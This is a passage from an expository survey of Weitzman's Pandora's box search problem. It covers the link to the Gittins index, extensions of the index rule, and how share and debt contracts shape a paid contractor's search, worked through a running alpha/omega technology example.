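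Beyhaghi and Cai credit Mark Armstrong in 2017 and Choi, Dai and Kim in 2018 with discovering this reduction independently of Kleinberg and colleagues. They trace an antecedent to a 2015 paper by Armstrong and John Vickers.

### The Gittins index

Weitzman's index is a special case of the Gittins index, which solves the multi-armed bandit problem. In that problem, a player faces several slot machines and plays one at a time. The machine she plays pays a reward and may change its state, while the others stay as they were. She wants the highest total reward, with later rewards discounted. John Gittins proved that she should always play the machine with the highest index, and that she can compute each machine's index separately, by comparing that machine with one that pays a fixed amount on every play. *Bandit Processes and Index Policies* (Weber, 2013) dates the theorem to 1972, seven years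 before Pandora's rule. Weitzman's reference list does not include Gittins.

A slot machine pays out on every play, whereas a searcher collects a single payoff at the end. To connect the two problems, Weber uses a game of golf with several balls, which Dumitriu, Tetali and Winkler studied in 2003. Each stroke has a cost and moves one ball to a random new position, and the game ends when any ball goes into the hole. To keep the total cost as low as possible, the player should always play the ball with the lowest index.

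Pandora's problem can be written as a golf game in which each project is a ball that needs two strokes. The first stroke costs c_i and moves the ball to a position that represents the payoff x_i. The second stroke sinks the ball and ends the game. It costs −x_i, which means the player receives the payoff. Golf indices measure cost, so the lowest golf index corresponds to the highest index in the search problem.

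This translation makes Pandora's rule simpler to state. Scully and Terenin define the index of a project that the searcher has already investigated as its payoff. At every step, the searcher then picks the project with the highest index. She investigates it if she hasn't already, and otherwise takes its payoff and stops.

The link to the Gittins index also explains the ratios used earlier to compute an index from a list of payoffs. For a slot machine, the Gittins index is the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted playing time that the player can get by choosing when to leave the machine. In the search problem, the chance of taking the project replaces playing time, and the player chooses which payoffs to accept instead of when to leave. To compute the ratio for a group of top results, multiply each payoff by its probability, add these up, subtract the cost, and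 divide by the probability of the group.

Capped values come from the theory of bandits too. Weber (1992), in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, proved Gittins's theorem without exchanging projects, and Kleinberg and colleagues relate their capped value to a quantity in that proof called the prevailing charge. In the golf version, a sponsor promises the player a prize if he sinks a ball, and makes the prize just large enough for him to start. Whenever the ball lands somewhere so bad that he would give up, the sponsor raises the prize just enough to keep him playing. The player breaks even on average, and the final prize reflects the worst position the ball has been in. A project has only two positions, with index z_i before the investigation and x_i after it, so the index of its worse position is the smaller of the two, which is the capped value. Scully and Terenin prove more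 generally that the best plan is worth the expected maximum, over all the options, of the lowest index each would reach if the player kept playing it to the end.

In the same paper, Weber proved that the value of a set of bandit projects has diminishing returns, meaning that a project adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. The formula for capped values implies the same for search. For example, omega is worth 28 alone but adds only 15.5 to a department that already has alpha, and alpha is worth 62.5 alone but adds 50 to a department that already has omega.

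The wider theory also covers a searcher who has to choose *k* projects instead of one. Her best plan is to keep taking the action with the highest index until she has chosen *k* projects, and it is worth the expected sum of the *k* highest capped values. An index rule also remains optimal when she investigates projects in stages. However, the theorem requires that there be only one way to proceed with each project. If she can either investigate a project or take it unseen, choosing the highest index is no longer optimal in general, although Scully and Terenin show that a modified version of the upper bound still holds.

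## Checking the assumptions, and what to do when they fail

Before relying on Pandora's rule, a searcher should check that her problem matches the one Weitzman solved. Weitzman called many of his assumptions unrealistic. A few can fail without harm. For example, if search costs are uncertain but unrelated to anything else, she can use their averages in the index equation. But most failures change the order of the search or when to stop, and some make the best plan too hard to compute.

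### A limit on the number of investigations

In Weitzman's own example of alpha and omega, the index rule fails if the department can develop only one technology. The department should then choose alpha, although omega has the higher index, because it could not try alpha if omega failed.

If the searcher may investigate only *m* of *n* projects, Weitzman would have her choose the best list of *m* and apply the rule to it. Capped values make each list easy to evaluate, but there are about 30 million ways to choose 10 projects out of 30. She can build a good list by repeatedly adding the project that most raises the expected maximum of the capped values. Because of diminishing returns, the resulting list is worth at least 63 per cent as much as the best one.

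Even the best fixed list may earn less than a plan that chooses the second technology after seeing the first result. Suppose the department has time for two investigations and there is a third technology, gamma, which costs 5 and pays 100 half the time and nothing otherwise. Its index is 90. Taking the two technologies with the highest indices, omega and gamma, earns 64 on average. The best list is omega and alpha, which earns 78. But the department can earn 80.25 by starting with gamma. If gamma pays nothing, it tries alpha. If gamma pays 100, it tries omega, because alpha cannot pay more than 100.

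Dynamic programming will find such plans when there are few projects. Beyhaghi and Cai also cite work by Chen, Beil and Duenyas that gives conditions for Pandora's rule to stay optimal in a purchasing problem despite a limit. For projects with deadlines, the 2026 paper mentioned at the start gives a plan that is guaranteed to achieve at least half the value of the best one.

### Results that predict other results

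Payoffs are correlated if the result of one investigation would change the searcher's estimate for another project. Suppose omega can succeed only if alpha pays 100. Omega's overall chance of success is still 0.2, but it is 0.4 after alpha pays 100 and zero after alpha pays 55. The indices computed in advance are still 70 for alpha and 140 for omega, so the rule starts with omega, which gives an expected value of 73.5. Starting with alpha gives 80.5, because the department can save the 20 it would spend on omega if alpha pays 55. This is also more than 78, the highest expected value of any plan when the payoffs were independent.

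Larger problems of this kind are much harder. In *Pandora's Box with Correlations*, Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues (2019) considered a searcher who knows the joint distribution only from past data. The first few results could in principle encode which project is best, and no practical amount of data would reveal the code. Chawla and colleagues therefore compared their method with the best plan that fixes the order in advance and adapts only the stopping point. Their main result is for the reverse problem, in which the searcher wants the lowest total of price and search costs. Their method's total is at most 9.22 times that of the best fixed-order plan.

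Gergatsouli and Tzamos lowered the factor to 4.428 by recomputing Weitzman's index as the search goes on:

1. Compute every project's index from current beliefs, and investigate the project with the lowest one.
2. Stop if the price found is no higher than that index.
3. Otherwise, update the beliefs, treat the investigated project as free to return to, and go back to step 1.

The factor of 4.428 holds when the searcher updates only on the fact that the price exceeded the index. If she updates on the exact price, the proven factor is 5.828, and she can no longer learn the method from a reasonable amount of data. When payoffs are independent, updating changes nothing, and the method is Pandora's rule.

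*Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (Bansal, Huang and Zhu, 2025) achieves the best factor so far, which is 4. No fast algorithm can guarantee a lower one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The algorithm solves a relaxed version of the problem instead of using an index. It then assigns each project a random arrival time based on the solution and investigates the projects in order of arrival. It stops when the time reaches half the lowest price found.

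These guarantees offer little to a searcher who wants the highest payoff after costs. To apply them to the department, one could define the price of a technology as 240 minus its saving. The best plan in the correlated example then has an average total of 159.5. A factor of 4 would allow a total of 638, which is a net loss of 398, when the department could have avoided any loss by doing nothing. Chawla and colleagues proved that no fast algorithm for the maximising version can guarantee any constant fraction of the best net payoff, even if the benchmark is only the best set of projects chosen in advance.

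For fully flexible plans in the price version, *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021) gives a factor that grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of possible scenarios. No one yet knows whether a constant factor is possible, a question Bansal and colleagues describe as equivalent to one about decision trees. A department with a few scenarios can solve the problem exactly. With more, it can try the recomputed index and test it by simulation.

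### Taking a project unseen

In Weitzman's model, the searcher cannot keep a project she has not investigated. This restriction fits a technology that does not exist until someone develops it, but it does not fit a university place, which a student can accept without visiting. Doval (2017) studied the problem without this restriction in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*.

Suppose the department could adopt alpha untested, at no cost, for an average saving of 77.5. Its best plan is then to develop omega and, if omega fails, adopt alpha untested. This plan is worth 90, compared with 78 if the department must investigate alpha before adopting it.

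Doval gives each project a second number, the backup value *b*, which solves

c = E[max(0, b − x)].

A project's backup value is the sure payoff at which the searcher is indifferent between investigating the project and taking it unseen. She investigates to find out whether she should avoid the project, so here the low payoffs matter. Alpha's backup value is 85, which is above its index of 70, so she should never investigate it, whatever payoff she has in hand. Omega's backup value is 25. If omega were the only project left, she would take it unseen if she had less than 25 in hand, investigate it if she had between 25 and 140, and ignore it if she had more than 140.

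With several projects, the two numbers are not enough to determine the best plan. Doval's example has three schools, and each visit costs 0.25.

| School | Possible values | Index |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 or 5, with chances 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 | 4 |
| B | 0 or 3, with equal chance | 2.5 |
| C | 0, 1.5 or 10, with chances 2/3, 17/60 and 1/20 | 5 |

If the student has offers only from A and B and must visit a school before accepting, the student should visit A first. If visits are optional, the student should visit B first, because if B turns out to be worth 0, the student can accept A unseen and save the cost of a visit. This plan is worth 2.625, against 2.5625 for starting with A. With all three offers, the student should visit C first and stop if it is worth 10. The next visit should be to A if C is worth 1.5 but to B if C is worth 0, so no ranking made in advance can produce the best order.

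Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no fast exact method exists unless P = NP. But Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, show that some optimal plan uses only two fixed orders and switches from one to the other at most once. Both papers also give algorithms that come as close to the best value as the user likes, though greater accuracy takes longer to compute.

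Most users can settle for a simpler plan, in which they commit in advance, for each project, either to investigate it before taking it or never to investigate it. In *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019), Beyhaghi and Kleinberg proved that the best plan of this type earns at least 63 per cent of the optimum, and at least 80 per cent when there are two projects. In their survey, Beyhaghi and Cai credit Guha and colleagues with proving in 2008 that the 80 per cent figure holds for any number of projects, in work on wireless networks that the wider field had overlooked.

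The best committing plan is easy to find because the searcher needs to take at most one project unseen. She first calculates the value of Pandora's rule in its ordinary form. Then, for each of the *n* projects, she treats that project as a sure payoff equal to its average payoff and applies the rule to the rest. She chooses the best of these *n* + 1 plans. In the department's case, the plans are worth 78 with nothing taken unseen, 90 with alpha unseen and 62.5 with omega unseen.

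### Investigation in stages

A searcher can often run a cheap test before deciding whether to pay for a full investigation. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that an index rule is still optimal in this case when each project has its own stages. *Nested Search* (Zhang 2026) extends the result to projects that share stages.

Zhang arranges the stages as a tree. Each stage has a cost and reveals some information, and each branch ends in a project. The searcher computes the indices backwards, starting with the final stages, where the usual equation applies. For an earlier stage, the index σ solves

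c = E[max(0, κ − σ)],

where κ is the highest capped value among the stages that this one opens up. The capped value of a stage is the smaller of its own index and that κ. At each step, the searcher pays for the available stage with the highest index, unless she already holds a payoff at least as high.

Suppose omega's development cost of 20 consists of 5 for a pilot and 15 for the remaining work. Half the time, the pilot shows that omega will fail. Otherwise, the remaining work succeeds with probability 0.4. After a good pilot, omega's index is 240 − 15/0.4 = 202.5. The pilot's index solves 5 = 0.2 × (202.5 − σ), so it is 177.5, compared with 140 for omega as a single investigation. The best plan is worth 85.5 instead of 78, because the department saves 15 half the time.

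Suppose the same pilot opens up two versions of omega, each of which costs 15 and succeeds with probability 0.4 if the pilot goes well. Their payoffs are correlated because a bad pilot rules out both, but the index rule still works. After a good pilot, at least one version would succeed with probability 0.64, so the pilot's index rises to 186.9. Zhang requires all correlation to come through shared stages like this pilot, so once the searcher knows the results of those stages, she can learn nothing more about one version from the other's result.

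She must also complete the stages in order and finish them before taking a project. If she can skip the pilot and go straight to full development, the index rule is no longer optimal in general. Beyhaghi and Cai report a result by Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik that, in this case, deciding in advance which projects to pilot can still achieve 63 per cent of the optimum. If a project can be reached by more than one route, so that the stages do not form a tree, guaranteeing even a small fixed fraction of the optimum is NP-hard.

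The searcher may be able to pay to look for projects not yet on her list. Pavan and Fershtman (2020), in *Sequential Learning with Endogenous Consideration Sets*, show that she can give looking for new projects its own index and compare it with the indices of the projects she already has. If the prospects for new projects stay the same or improve, she never returns to the old projects after looking for new ones. If the prospects get worse, she may return to them, and she can compute the index for looking further as if each attempt were the last.

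### Learning the distributions during the search

An employer who interviews graduates of two colleges may not know how good each college's graduates usually are. The employer then learns from each interview about the remaining candidates from the same college. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows that the searcher can often just recompute the index of each type after every result and continue with the type whose index is highest.

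In Adam's example, there are many red and many green projects. Each costs 0.1 and pays 1 or nothing. The searcher initially puts the chance of success at 0.5 for red and 0.3 for green, which gives indices of 0.8 and 0.67. She lowers her estimate for a type whenever one of its projects fails. After one red failure, red's index falls to 0.6, so she switches to green. If every attempt fails, she tries red, green, red, red, green and red, and then gives up. A searcher who knew the chances were 0.5 and 0.3 would have tried every red project before any green one.

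The method is optimal if, after each result, the type's index either does not rise or is no higher than the payoff just found. This condition holds for several common ways of learning, including some that are not fully rational. It fails if a result could be high enough to end the search had it come from another type, but so encouraging about its own type that the searcher wants to continue. The method also fails in general if results from one type change the index of another, which is again the problem of correlated payoffs.

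If the searcher has past data, she can estimate the distributions before she starts. Beyhaghi and Cai cite a result by Fu and Lin that, for independent payoffs, she needs a number of samples roughly proportional to *n*/ε² to come within ε of the best value with high probability.

### Losing earlier finds

Job candidates accept other offers and houses sell, so a searcher who moves on may lose what she has found. This makes no difference to the department if it starts with omega, because it never returns to an earlier payoff. But suppose it has only alpha and the project with three possible payoffs described earlier, whose index is 60. If the department finds 55 at alpha, under Pandora's rule it goes on to the other project, because 55 is below 60. Going on is worth 57.5 with recall but only 40 without it, so without recall the department should accept the 55.

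Beyhaghi and Cai's survey describes two substitutes for Weitzman's index. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a simple threshold for accepting a payoff secures at least half of the best possible value, even if someone else sets the order. When the searcher can choose the order, algorithms can come as close to the optimum as she likes.

### Investigating several projects at once

A company that tests advertisements on groups of users gets all the results of a round at once. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) studies searches in which each round has a setup cost and covers a limited number of projects. Without a setup cost, the searcher loses nothing by investigating projects one at a time, and Weitzman's original rule applies.

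Ranking projects separately can be misleading when each round of search has a setup cost. Suppose the setup cost is 10 and each round has room for two projects. Project A costs 1 and pays 100 with probability 0.1. Project B costs 1 and pays 9 for certain. Project D costs 91 and pays 100 for certain. Each project loses money on average if searched alone, and so does D when paired with either A or B, but A and B together earn 6.1 on average. The indices are 90 for A, 9 for D and 8 for B, so a searcher who paired only projects next to each other in the ranking would never find the profitable pair.

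If projects are repeatable, like queries to a language model, each whole batch has an index. The searcher repeats the batch with the highest index until a result exceeds that index. If each project can be used only once, finding the best plan is NP-hard whenever the limit per round is fixed at three or more. Dughmi and colleagues prove that some fixed set of batches, searched by Pandora's rule, earns at least half of the optimum, but their proof does not give a way to find that set. When the limit can vary with the problem, it is NP-hard even to determine whether any plan makes a profit. Their algorithms therefore have a weaker guarantee. For single-use projects, the resulting plan would be worth at least about 52 per cent of the true optimum if its costs were counted at only about 52 per cent of their actual amount.

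Costs can also depend on each other without batches, as when a student visits two nearby universities on one trip. Beyhaghi and Cai cite work by Berger and colleagues on such costs. If each extra investigation costs less the more the searcher has already done, a fixed order is still optimal, but finding even an approximately optimal plan can take an exponential number of calculations.

### Payoffs that depend on more than the best result

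Weitzman assumed that a searcher gets nothing from the projects she investigates but does not take. This assumption fails for a student choosing a main subject, who benefits even from courses in subjects she doesn't choose. Olszewski and Weber, in *A More General Pandora Rule?*, asked whether a more general index could handle such cases. They let the total payoff depend on everything found, provided that an extra find never reduces it and adds less when other finds are better.

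They show that a general index rule can be optimal for all costs and distributions only if the best find is worth some amount u(x) and every other find is worth g(x), with the same g for all of them. In that case the problem reduces to Weitzman's. The searcher replaces each cost c with c − E[g(x)] and each payoff x with u(x) − g(x), then follows the original rule.

Suppose the organisation can license out any technology it develops but does not use, for a tenth of the saving. Alpha's cost falls to 15 − 7.75 = 7.25 and its payoffs become 90 and 49.5, which raises its index from 70 to 75.5. Omega's cost falls to 15.2 and its top payoff to 216, so its index stays at 140. At a fifth of the saving, alpha's average licence fee would be 15.5, more than its cost of 15, so the department should develop alpha whatever happens with omega.

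The same substitution covers one form of risk aversion. If the searcher cares about u(x) instead of x but still subtracts search costs in full, she can compute the indices from u(x), with g equal to zero. If her attitude to risk applies to what remains after costs, money already spent can affect her next choice, so this method fails. In that case, Weitzman expected the best plan to favour less risky projects.

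### Choosing several projects under a constraint

According to Beyhaghi and Cai, Kleinberg and colleagues were the first to apply capped values to problems where the searcher selects several projects under a constraint. In 2018, Singla extended their technique to a wider range of problems by starting from greedy algorithms for the versions with free information. A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the most valuable option that still fits the constraint. When information is costly, the searcher again ranks uninvestigated projects by index and investigated ones by payoff. But when an investigated project ranks first, she selects it permanently, drops any projects that no longer fit, and continues instead of stopping.

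If the greedy algorithm guarantees a certain fraction of the optimum when information is free, Singla's version guarantees the same fraction when information is costly. If the searcher can choose at most one project per department, greedy choice is optimal, and so is the index rule. If the searcher is assigning technologies to factories, one to each, greedy choice guarantees only half the optimum. Beyhaghi and Cai list similar results for budgets, networks and facility location.

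A deadline is harder to deal with when the searcher does not know how long each job will take. *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (Barak, Berlin and colleagues, 2025) considers jobs with known values and costs but uncertain durations. The searcher pays for a job when she starts it and gets nothing if it overruns the deadline. Pandora's rule needs only a fixed order and the option to stop, but a policy of this kind can do arbitrarily badly here. Its shortfall can grow with the square root of the ratio of a job's cost to its net gain, so the danger is greatest for jobs that barely repay their cost. The searcher can secure a constant fraction of the optimum by also setting a minimum remaining time for each job and skipping the job if less time is left.

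### Which rule to use

| What differs from Weitzman's problem | Does an index rule survive? | Best known substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Only *m* of *n* projects can be investigated | Only within a chosen list | Dynamic programming for few projects; otherwise a list built from capped values |
| Correlated payoffs | Only if the correlation comes through shared stages | For lowest total cost, within a factor of 4 (Bansal and colleagues), or 4.428 with a recomputed index; for highest net payoff, no fast method guarantees a constant fraction |
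| Projects can be taken unseen | Not in general | The best of *n* + 1 simple plans, worth at least 80 per cent of the optimum; slower algorithms come closer |
| Investigation in stages | Yes, if the stages form a tree and none can be skipped | Indices computed backwards (Zhang) |
| New projects can be found | Yes, under Pavan and Fershtman's conditions | A separate index for looking further |
| Distributions learned during the search | Yes, if good news is never too strong and types are unrelated | Indices recomputed after each result (Adam) |
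| No recall | Not in general | A threshold worth at least half of the optimum; slower algorithms come closer |
| Projects investigated in batches | Yes for repeatable projects, no for others | Algorithms whose guarantee counts costs at a discount (Dughmi and colleagues) |
| Investigations that make later ones cheaper | A fixed order is optimal but hard to find | No fast general method |
| Payoff depends on all results | Only if the problem reduces to Weitzman's | Adjusted costs and payoffs (Olszewski and Weber) |
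| Several projects selected | Yes where greedy choice is optimal | Singla's version of the greedy algorithm, with the same guarantee |
| Jobs of uncertain length before a deadline | No | A fixed order with a skipping threshold for each job (Barak and colleagues) |

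## Predicting how a paid agent will search

A company that hires a contractor can predict the contractor's search with the same arithmetic it would use for its own. If w(x) is the payment for a result with payoff x, the contractor faces Weitzman's problem with w(x) in place of x, as Ezra and colleagues observe. A project's induced index is the z that solves

c = E[max(0, w(x) − z)].

The contractor follows Pandora's rule with these indices, skips any project whose index is negative, and hands over the result that pays it most. All the earlier methods for computing an index still work. The table shows the resulting indices for alpha and omega under several payment rules.

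| Payment to the contractor | Alpha's induced index | Omega's induced index | What the contractor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole saving | 70 | 140 | Omega, then alpha if omega fails |
| 30 for any saving | 15 | −14 | Alpha only |
| 120 for a saving above 200 | −15 | 20 | Omega only |
| 30 per cent of the saving | 8.25 | −5.6 | Alpha only |
| 50 per cent of the saving | 23.75 | 20 | Alpha only |
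| 60 per cent of the saving | 31.5 | 44 | Omega, then alpha if omega fails |
| Everything above 70 | 0 | 70 | Omega, then perhaps alpha if omega fails |
| Everything above 80 | −5 | 60 | Omega only |

The second and third rules are the flat fee and the bonus described at the start. Under a flat fee, the contractor earns the same for any saving, so only the cost per success matters. This cost is 15 for alpha and 100 for omega, so no fee, however large, would lead the contractor to search omega first.

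### Paying a share

Under a share contract, the contractor receives a fixed fraction s of the saving. Omega's induced index is 240s − 100 when s is at least 5/12, the share at which the index reaches zero. Alpha's is 77.5s − 15 when s is at most 2/3. Above 2/3, the contractor's payment for a saving of 55 is less than the index, and alpha's formula becomes 100s − 30.

The contractor receives only a share s of the payoff but bears the full cost of searching, and so searches like an owner whose costhave been divided by s. With a half share, the equivalent costs are 30 for alpha and 40 for omega. At those costs, an owner's index would be 47.5 for alpha and 40 for omega, and halving these gives the figures in the table. Omega loses its lead because its index falls more than alpha's when costs rise.

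For projects that either succeed or fail, the induced index is sR − c/p. If all successes are worth the same, the agent's share doesn't affect the order in which the agent tries projects, only how many the agent is willing to try. If the prizes differ, a smaller share favours projects with a small prize and a low cost per success over those with a large prize and a high cost per success.

Ezra and colleagues derive the share at which a project becomes worth investigating. For an agent who already holds a result with payoff y, it is

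s = c / E[max(0, x − y)].

Before it has found any saving, the contractor needs a share of about 0.194 to develop alpha and 0.417 to develop omega. If alpha has yielded a saving of 55, the contractor needs 0.541 to go on to omega, and if alpha has yielded 100, it needs 0.714.

If the contractor's share is between 0.194 and about 0.523, it develops alpha and stops, whatever alpha saves. Above that range, omega ranks ahead of alpha, and the contractor follows the plan the company would choose for itself. The contractor's behaviour changes only at these two shares, so raising its share from 20 to 50 per cent would gain the company nothing.

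A share also makes the agent too willing to stop searching. A contractor paid 60 per cent of the saving would not try omega if it already had a process that saved more than 73, because its payment for that process would exceed omega's induced index of 44. An owner would try omega unless it already had a process that saved at least 140. The difference does no harm when the contractor starts with omega and has no other process yet. But if it already had a process that saved 100, it would hand that over and stop, although the company would want it to try omega.

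Ezra et al. and Hoefer et al. both show that a project's induced index, plotted against the share, is a series of straight lines that get steeper. Each line's slope is the average payoff among the results that pay more than the index. Because the slope changes, two projects can change places in the search order more than once. Suppose another technology costs 10 and saves 88 half the time, so that its induced index is 88s − 20. Alpha comes before it at shares below 0.476, after it between 0.476 and 0.833, and before it again above 0.833. But the number of shares at which the agent's behaviour can change grows at most in proportion to *n*²*m*, where *m* is the number of possible payoffs, so a principal can list them all.

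### Paying everything above a fixed level

Under a debt contract with level d, the principal keeps everything up to d and the agent keeps the rest, so w(x) = max(0, x − d). For any z that is not negative, the payment exceeds z by exactly as much as the payoff exceeds d + z. The equation for the induced index becomes

c = E[max(0, x − (d + z))],

which means that d + z is the project's original index. As Durandard and colleagues point out, a common debt level lowers every index by the same amount, d, and keeps the projects in order. At a level of 70, omega's index falls from 140 to 70 and alpha's from 70 to 0.

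The agent also stops at the right time if it has found a result above the debt level, d. Its payment for that result and the next project's index are both d lower than they would be for an owner, so comparing them leads to the same decision.

The rule about indices applies only to projects whose original index is at or above the debt level d. If a project's original index is below d, its induced index is negative and the agent never investigates it. At a debt level of 80, the contractor stops searching when omega fails, although alpha would still be worth 62.5 to an owner. A high debt level therefore keeps the search in the right order but can end it too early.

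Other payment rules can change the order even among projects with high indices. Suppose one project is certain to pay 100 and costs 40, and another is certain to pay 55 and costs 5. Their indices are 60 and 50, so an owner would start with the first. An agent who pays the costs and receives half the payoff would earn 10 from the first and 22.5 from the second, and so would start with the second. Durandard and colleagues use pairs of sure projects like these to show that a contract can preserve the order of every possible set of projects with indices above some level only if it pays the agent exactly one extra unit for each extra unit of payoff above that level. A contract that gives the agent only part of the excess over the debt level, or caps the payment, will lead the agent to search some sets of projects in the wrong order.

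Durandard and colleagues argue that the principal usually wants the agent to take risks in a search, because the agent can try something else if a risky project fails. Debt encourages such risks, though economists often criticise it for this because borrowers take them at the lender's expense. A debt contract removes the agent's reward for a safe but mediocre result, while a share contract gives the agent part of the value of such a result. The contract that produces the better search may still earn the principal less, because it may pay the agent too much.

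### When the agent has interests of its own

An agent may care which result the principal accepts for reasons other than the payment. Hoefer and colleagues give the example of an estate agent who earns an internal commission on certain houses. If a result is worth an amount a to the agent in addition to the payment, the induced index solves

c = E[max(0, a + w(x) − z)].

For a project that either succeeds or fails, the agent's index is a + w − c/p, where a is the agent's private value for a success, w is the payment for a success, c is the cost of examining the project, and p is its probability of success. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018), Jon and Robert Kleinberg consider such an agent without payments. The agent ranks projects by a − c/p, while the principal would rank them by the principal's own value for a success minus c/p. These rankings can differ even though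 both agree on every cost and probability.

Suppose the contractor owns a patent on alpha and will collect a licence fee of 25 if the company adopts it. Alpha's induced index is then 10 even without payment, so the contractor would develop it. Each unit of payment for an omega success raises omega's index by one unit once that index is no longer negative. If the company pays only for an omega success, it must therefore offer more than 110 to make the contractor try omega first. If the company instead offers a share of any saving, that share must exceed about 0.679, compared with 0.523 without the patent.

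Under a debt level of 70, the licence fee raises alpha's induced index from 0 to 25, still below omega's 70. The fee helps the company here because it gives the contractor a positive reason to develop alpha if omega fails. A fee above 70 would put alpha first, so a common debt level no longer guarantees the right order when the agent has interests of its own.

### Ties

Without the licence fee, alpha's induced index under a debt level of 70 is zero. If omega fails, the contractor's expected payment from alpha is 15, the same as alpha's cost, so the contractor is indifferent between trying alpha and stopping. If it tries alpha and finds a saving of 55, it is paid nothing whether or not it hands over the result.

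Both decisions affect how much the company keeps. It keeps 64 on average if the contractor develops alpha and hands over whatever it finds. This falls to 42 if the contractor hands over alpha's result only when it saves 100, and to 14 if the contractor stops as soon as omega fails.

Good contracts tend to leave the agent indifferent between search plans. If an agent strictly prefers one plan to all others, the principal can usually cut a payment slightly without changing the agent's behaviour. Under a share contract, for example, the principal wants the lowest share that still leads the agent to follow a given plan, and at that share the agent is usually indifferent between this plan and another. When both sides know the projects and the agent has no private interests, the best contract in Hoefer and colleagues' model sets every induced index to zero.

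Economists usually assume, mainly for technical reasons, that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. At a share of exactly 85/162.5, or about 0.523, the contractor earns 25.5 on average whether it starts with omega or develops only alpha. The company keeps 52.5 on average in the first case and 37.0 in the second. If the contractor chose alpha at this tie, the company would have to offer more than that share to put omega first. There would then be no lowest share that worked, because any larger share could be reduced slightly and still be high enough.

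In *Sequential Linear Contracts on Matroids*, Pashkovich, Skitsko and Xing (2026) study share contracts under which the agent may hand over several results. They show that when several plans tie as best for the agent, the principal does best under the one that costs the agent most. That plan must also pay the agent more to leave him equally well off, and under a share contract a plan that pays the agent more is also worth more to the principal. In the example, starting with omega costs the contractor 32 on average, while developing only alpha costs 15.

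Other contracts require more work. Projects may tie with each other, a payment in hand may equal the next index, and two results may pay the same. A free project adds another ambiguity because its index is not unique. When many projects tie, there are too many possible orders to check one by one. Hoefer and colleagues find the best order for the principal by turning the choice into a second Pandora's problem:

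1. Investigate free projects first, which never hurts the principal.
2. Group the other projects by induced index, and take the groups in descending order.
3. For each project in a group, separate the results that pay more than the index, at which the agent must stop, from those that pay exactly the index, at which it may stop.
4. Calculate the average amount the principal keeps from the "must stop" results. Add the "may stop" results one at a time, starting with the best for the principal, as long as each one raises the average.
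5. Investigate the projects within each group in descending order of this average. When the agent may stop, it should do so if the principal would keep more from the result in hand than the next project's average.

The average is itself an index. The principal pays nothing for an investigation, but she faces a risk that acts like a cost, because a result that pays the agent well makes it stop even if she would prefer a result it found earlier. At the share of 0.523, the only omega result that stops the search leaves the company 114.5, while alpha's two results leave it 37.0 on average, so the contractor should start with omega.

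The principal can also pay a little extra instead of relying on the agent's goodwill to break ties in her favour. Ezra and colleagues analyse a contract that adds to each payment a small fraction ε of what the principal would otherwise keep. This raises the agent's average earnings from any plan by ε times the principal's average earnings from that plan. Among plans that used to tie, the agent now strictly prefers the one that is best for the principal, who gives up only a fraction ε of her earnings.

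The fraction must be small enough not to change the agent's other preferences. Ezra and colleagues show that if no payment changes by more than δ, no induced index does either. The change is therefore safe if any two unequal values among the indices and payments differ by more than 2δ. With a debt level of 70 and an ε of 1 per cent, the company keeps 63.4 on average, compared with 64 if it could rely on the agent's goodwill.

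For debt contracts, Durandard and colleagues suggest a different adjustment: paying the agent εx whenever that is more than x − d. If ε is 1 per cent, the contractor receives 0.55 for a saving of 55, and its payments for savings of 100 and 240 stay the same. Alpha's induced index rises from 0 to 0.275, so the contractor develops alpha when omega fails and hands over even the smaller saving. The extra payment costs the company 0.22 on average and leaves it with 63.8.

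## Choosing payments when both sides know the projects

If the company knows every cost and probability as well as the contractor does, it can predict the contractor's search under any contract and look for the contract that leaves it the most after paying the contractor. How much it can keep depends on whether payments may differ between projects, and on whether the contractor cares about anything besides money.

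### A debt level for each project

If the company can see which project a result came from, it can set a separate payment rule for each. Hoefer and colleagues prove that the principal can then obtain the first best from an agent who cares only about money. She gives every project its own debt contract, with the debt level equal to that project's original index:

payment for a payoff x from project i = max(0, x − z_i).

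In the example, the levels are 70 for alpha and 140 for omega.

| Result handed over | Payment | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, saving 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Alpha, saving 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Omega, saving 240 | 100 | 140 |

The contractor develops omega first, then alpha if omega fails. The company keeps 140 with probability 0.2, 70 with probability 0.4 and 55 with probability 0.4. This averages 78, the most it could expect to earn by searching itself. If the debt level were 70 for both projects, the company would keep 64 on average, because it would pay the contractor 170 instead of 100 when omega succeeds.

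No contract can give the principal more than the first best, so this one is optimal if it gives her that much. The proof shows that Pandora's rule, applied to the original payoffs, is one of the agent's best plans under this contract.

1. By the definition of the index, the average of max(0, x − z_i) is c_i. The average payment for each project therefore equals its cost, and every induced index is zero.
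2. As long as the agent has found only results that pay nothing, he is indifferent between stopping and investigating any of the remaining projects. He is therefore willing to take them in the principal's preferred order.
3. When a result pays something, the agent must stop, because the payment exceeds every remaining induced index. This happens exactly when the payoff exceeds the project's original index. The remaining projects have indices no higher than that, so the principal wants him to stop too.
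4. If several results pay nothing, he is willing to hand over the best of them.

Under this plan the agent stops at the first positive payment he finds and collects it, so he never passes up a positive payment. His payments therefore equal his search costs on average. The principal receives the best plan's payoff and pays only these costs, so the outcome is the first best.

The principal keeps each project's capped value, and the agent takes the place of the imaginary investor in Kleinberg and colleagues' proof. Hoefer and colleagues say that their idea is partly based on that proof.

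The company's profit under this contract depends heavily on how the contractor breaks ties. The contractor's average profit from any plan is minus the average excess it gives up. Five of the nine plans give up nothing, so each gives the contractor zero profit. Depending on which of the five the contractor picks, the company keeps 78, 71, 62.5, 28 or nothing. The extra payment described earlier, a fraction ε of what the company would otherwise keep, removes the problem. The fraction need not be small in this case, because the plan that creates the most total value is also among the contractor's best under the original payments. At 1 per cent, the company keeps 77.2 and the contractor earns 0.8. At 10 per cent, they get 70.2 and 7.8, so the company can also use the fraction to give the contractor whatever profit the contractor insists on.

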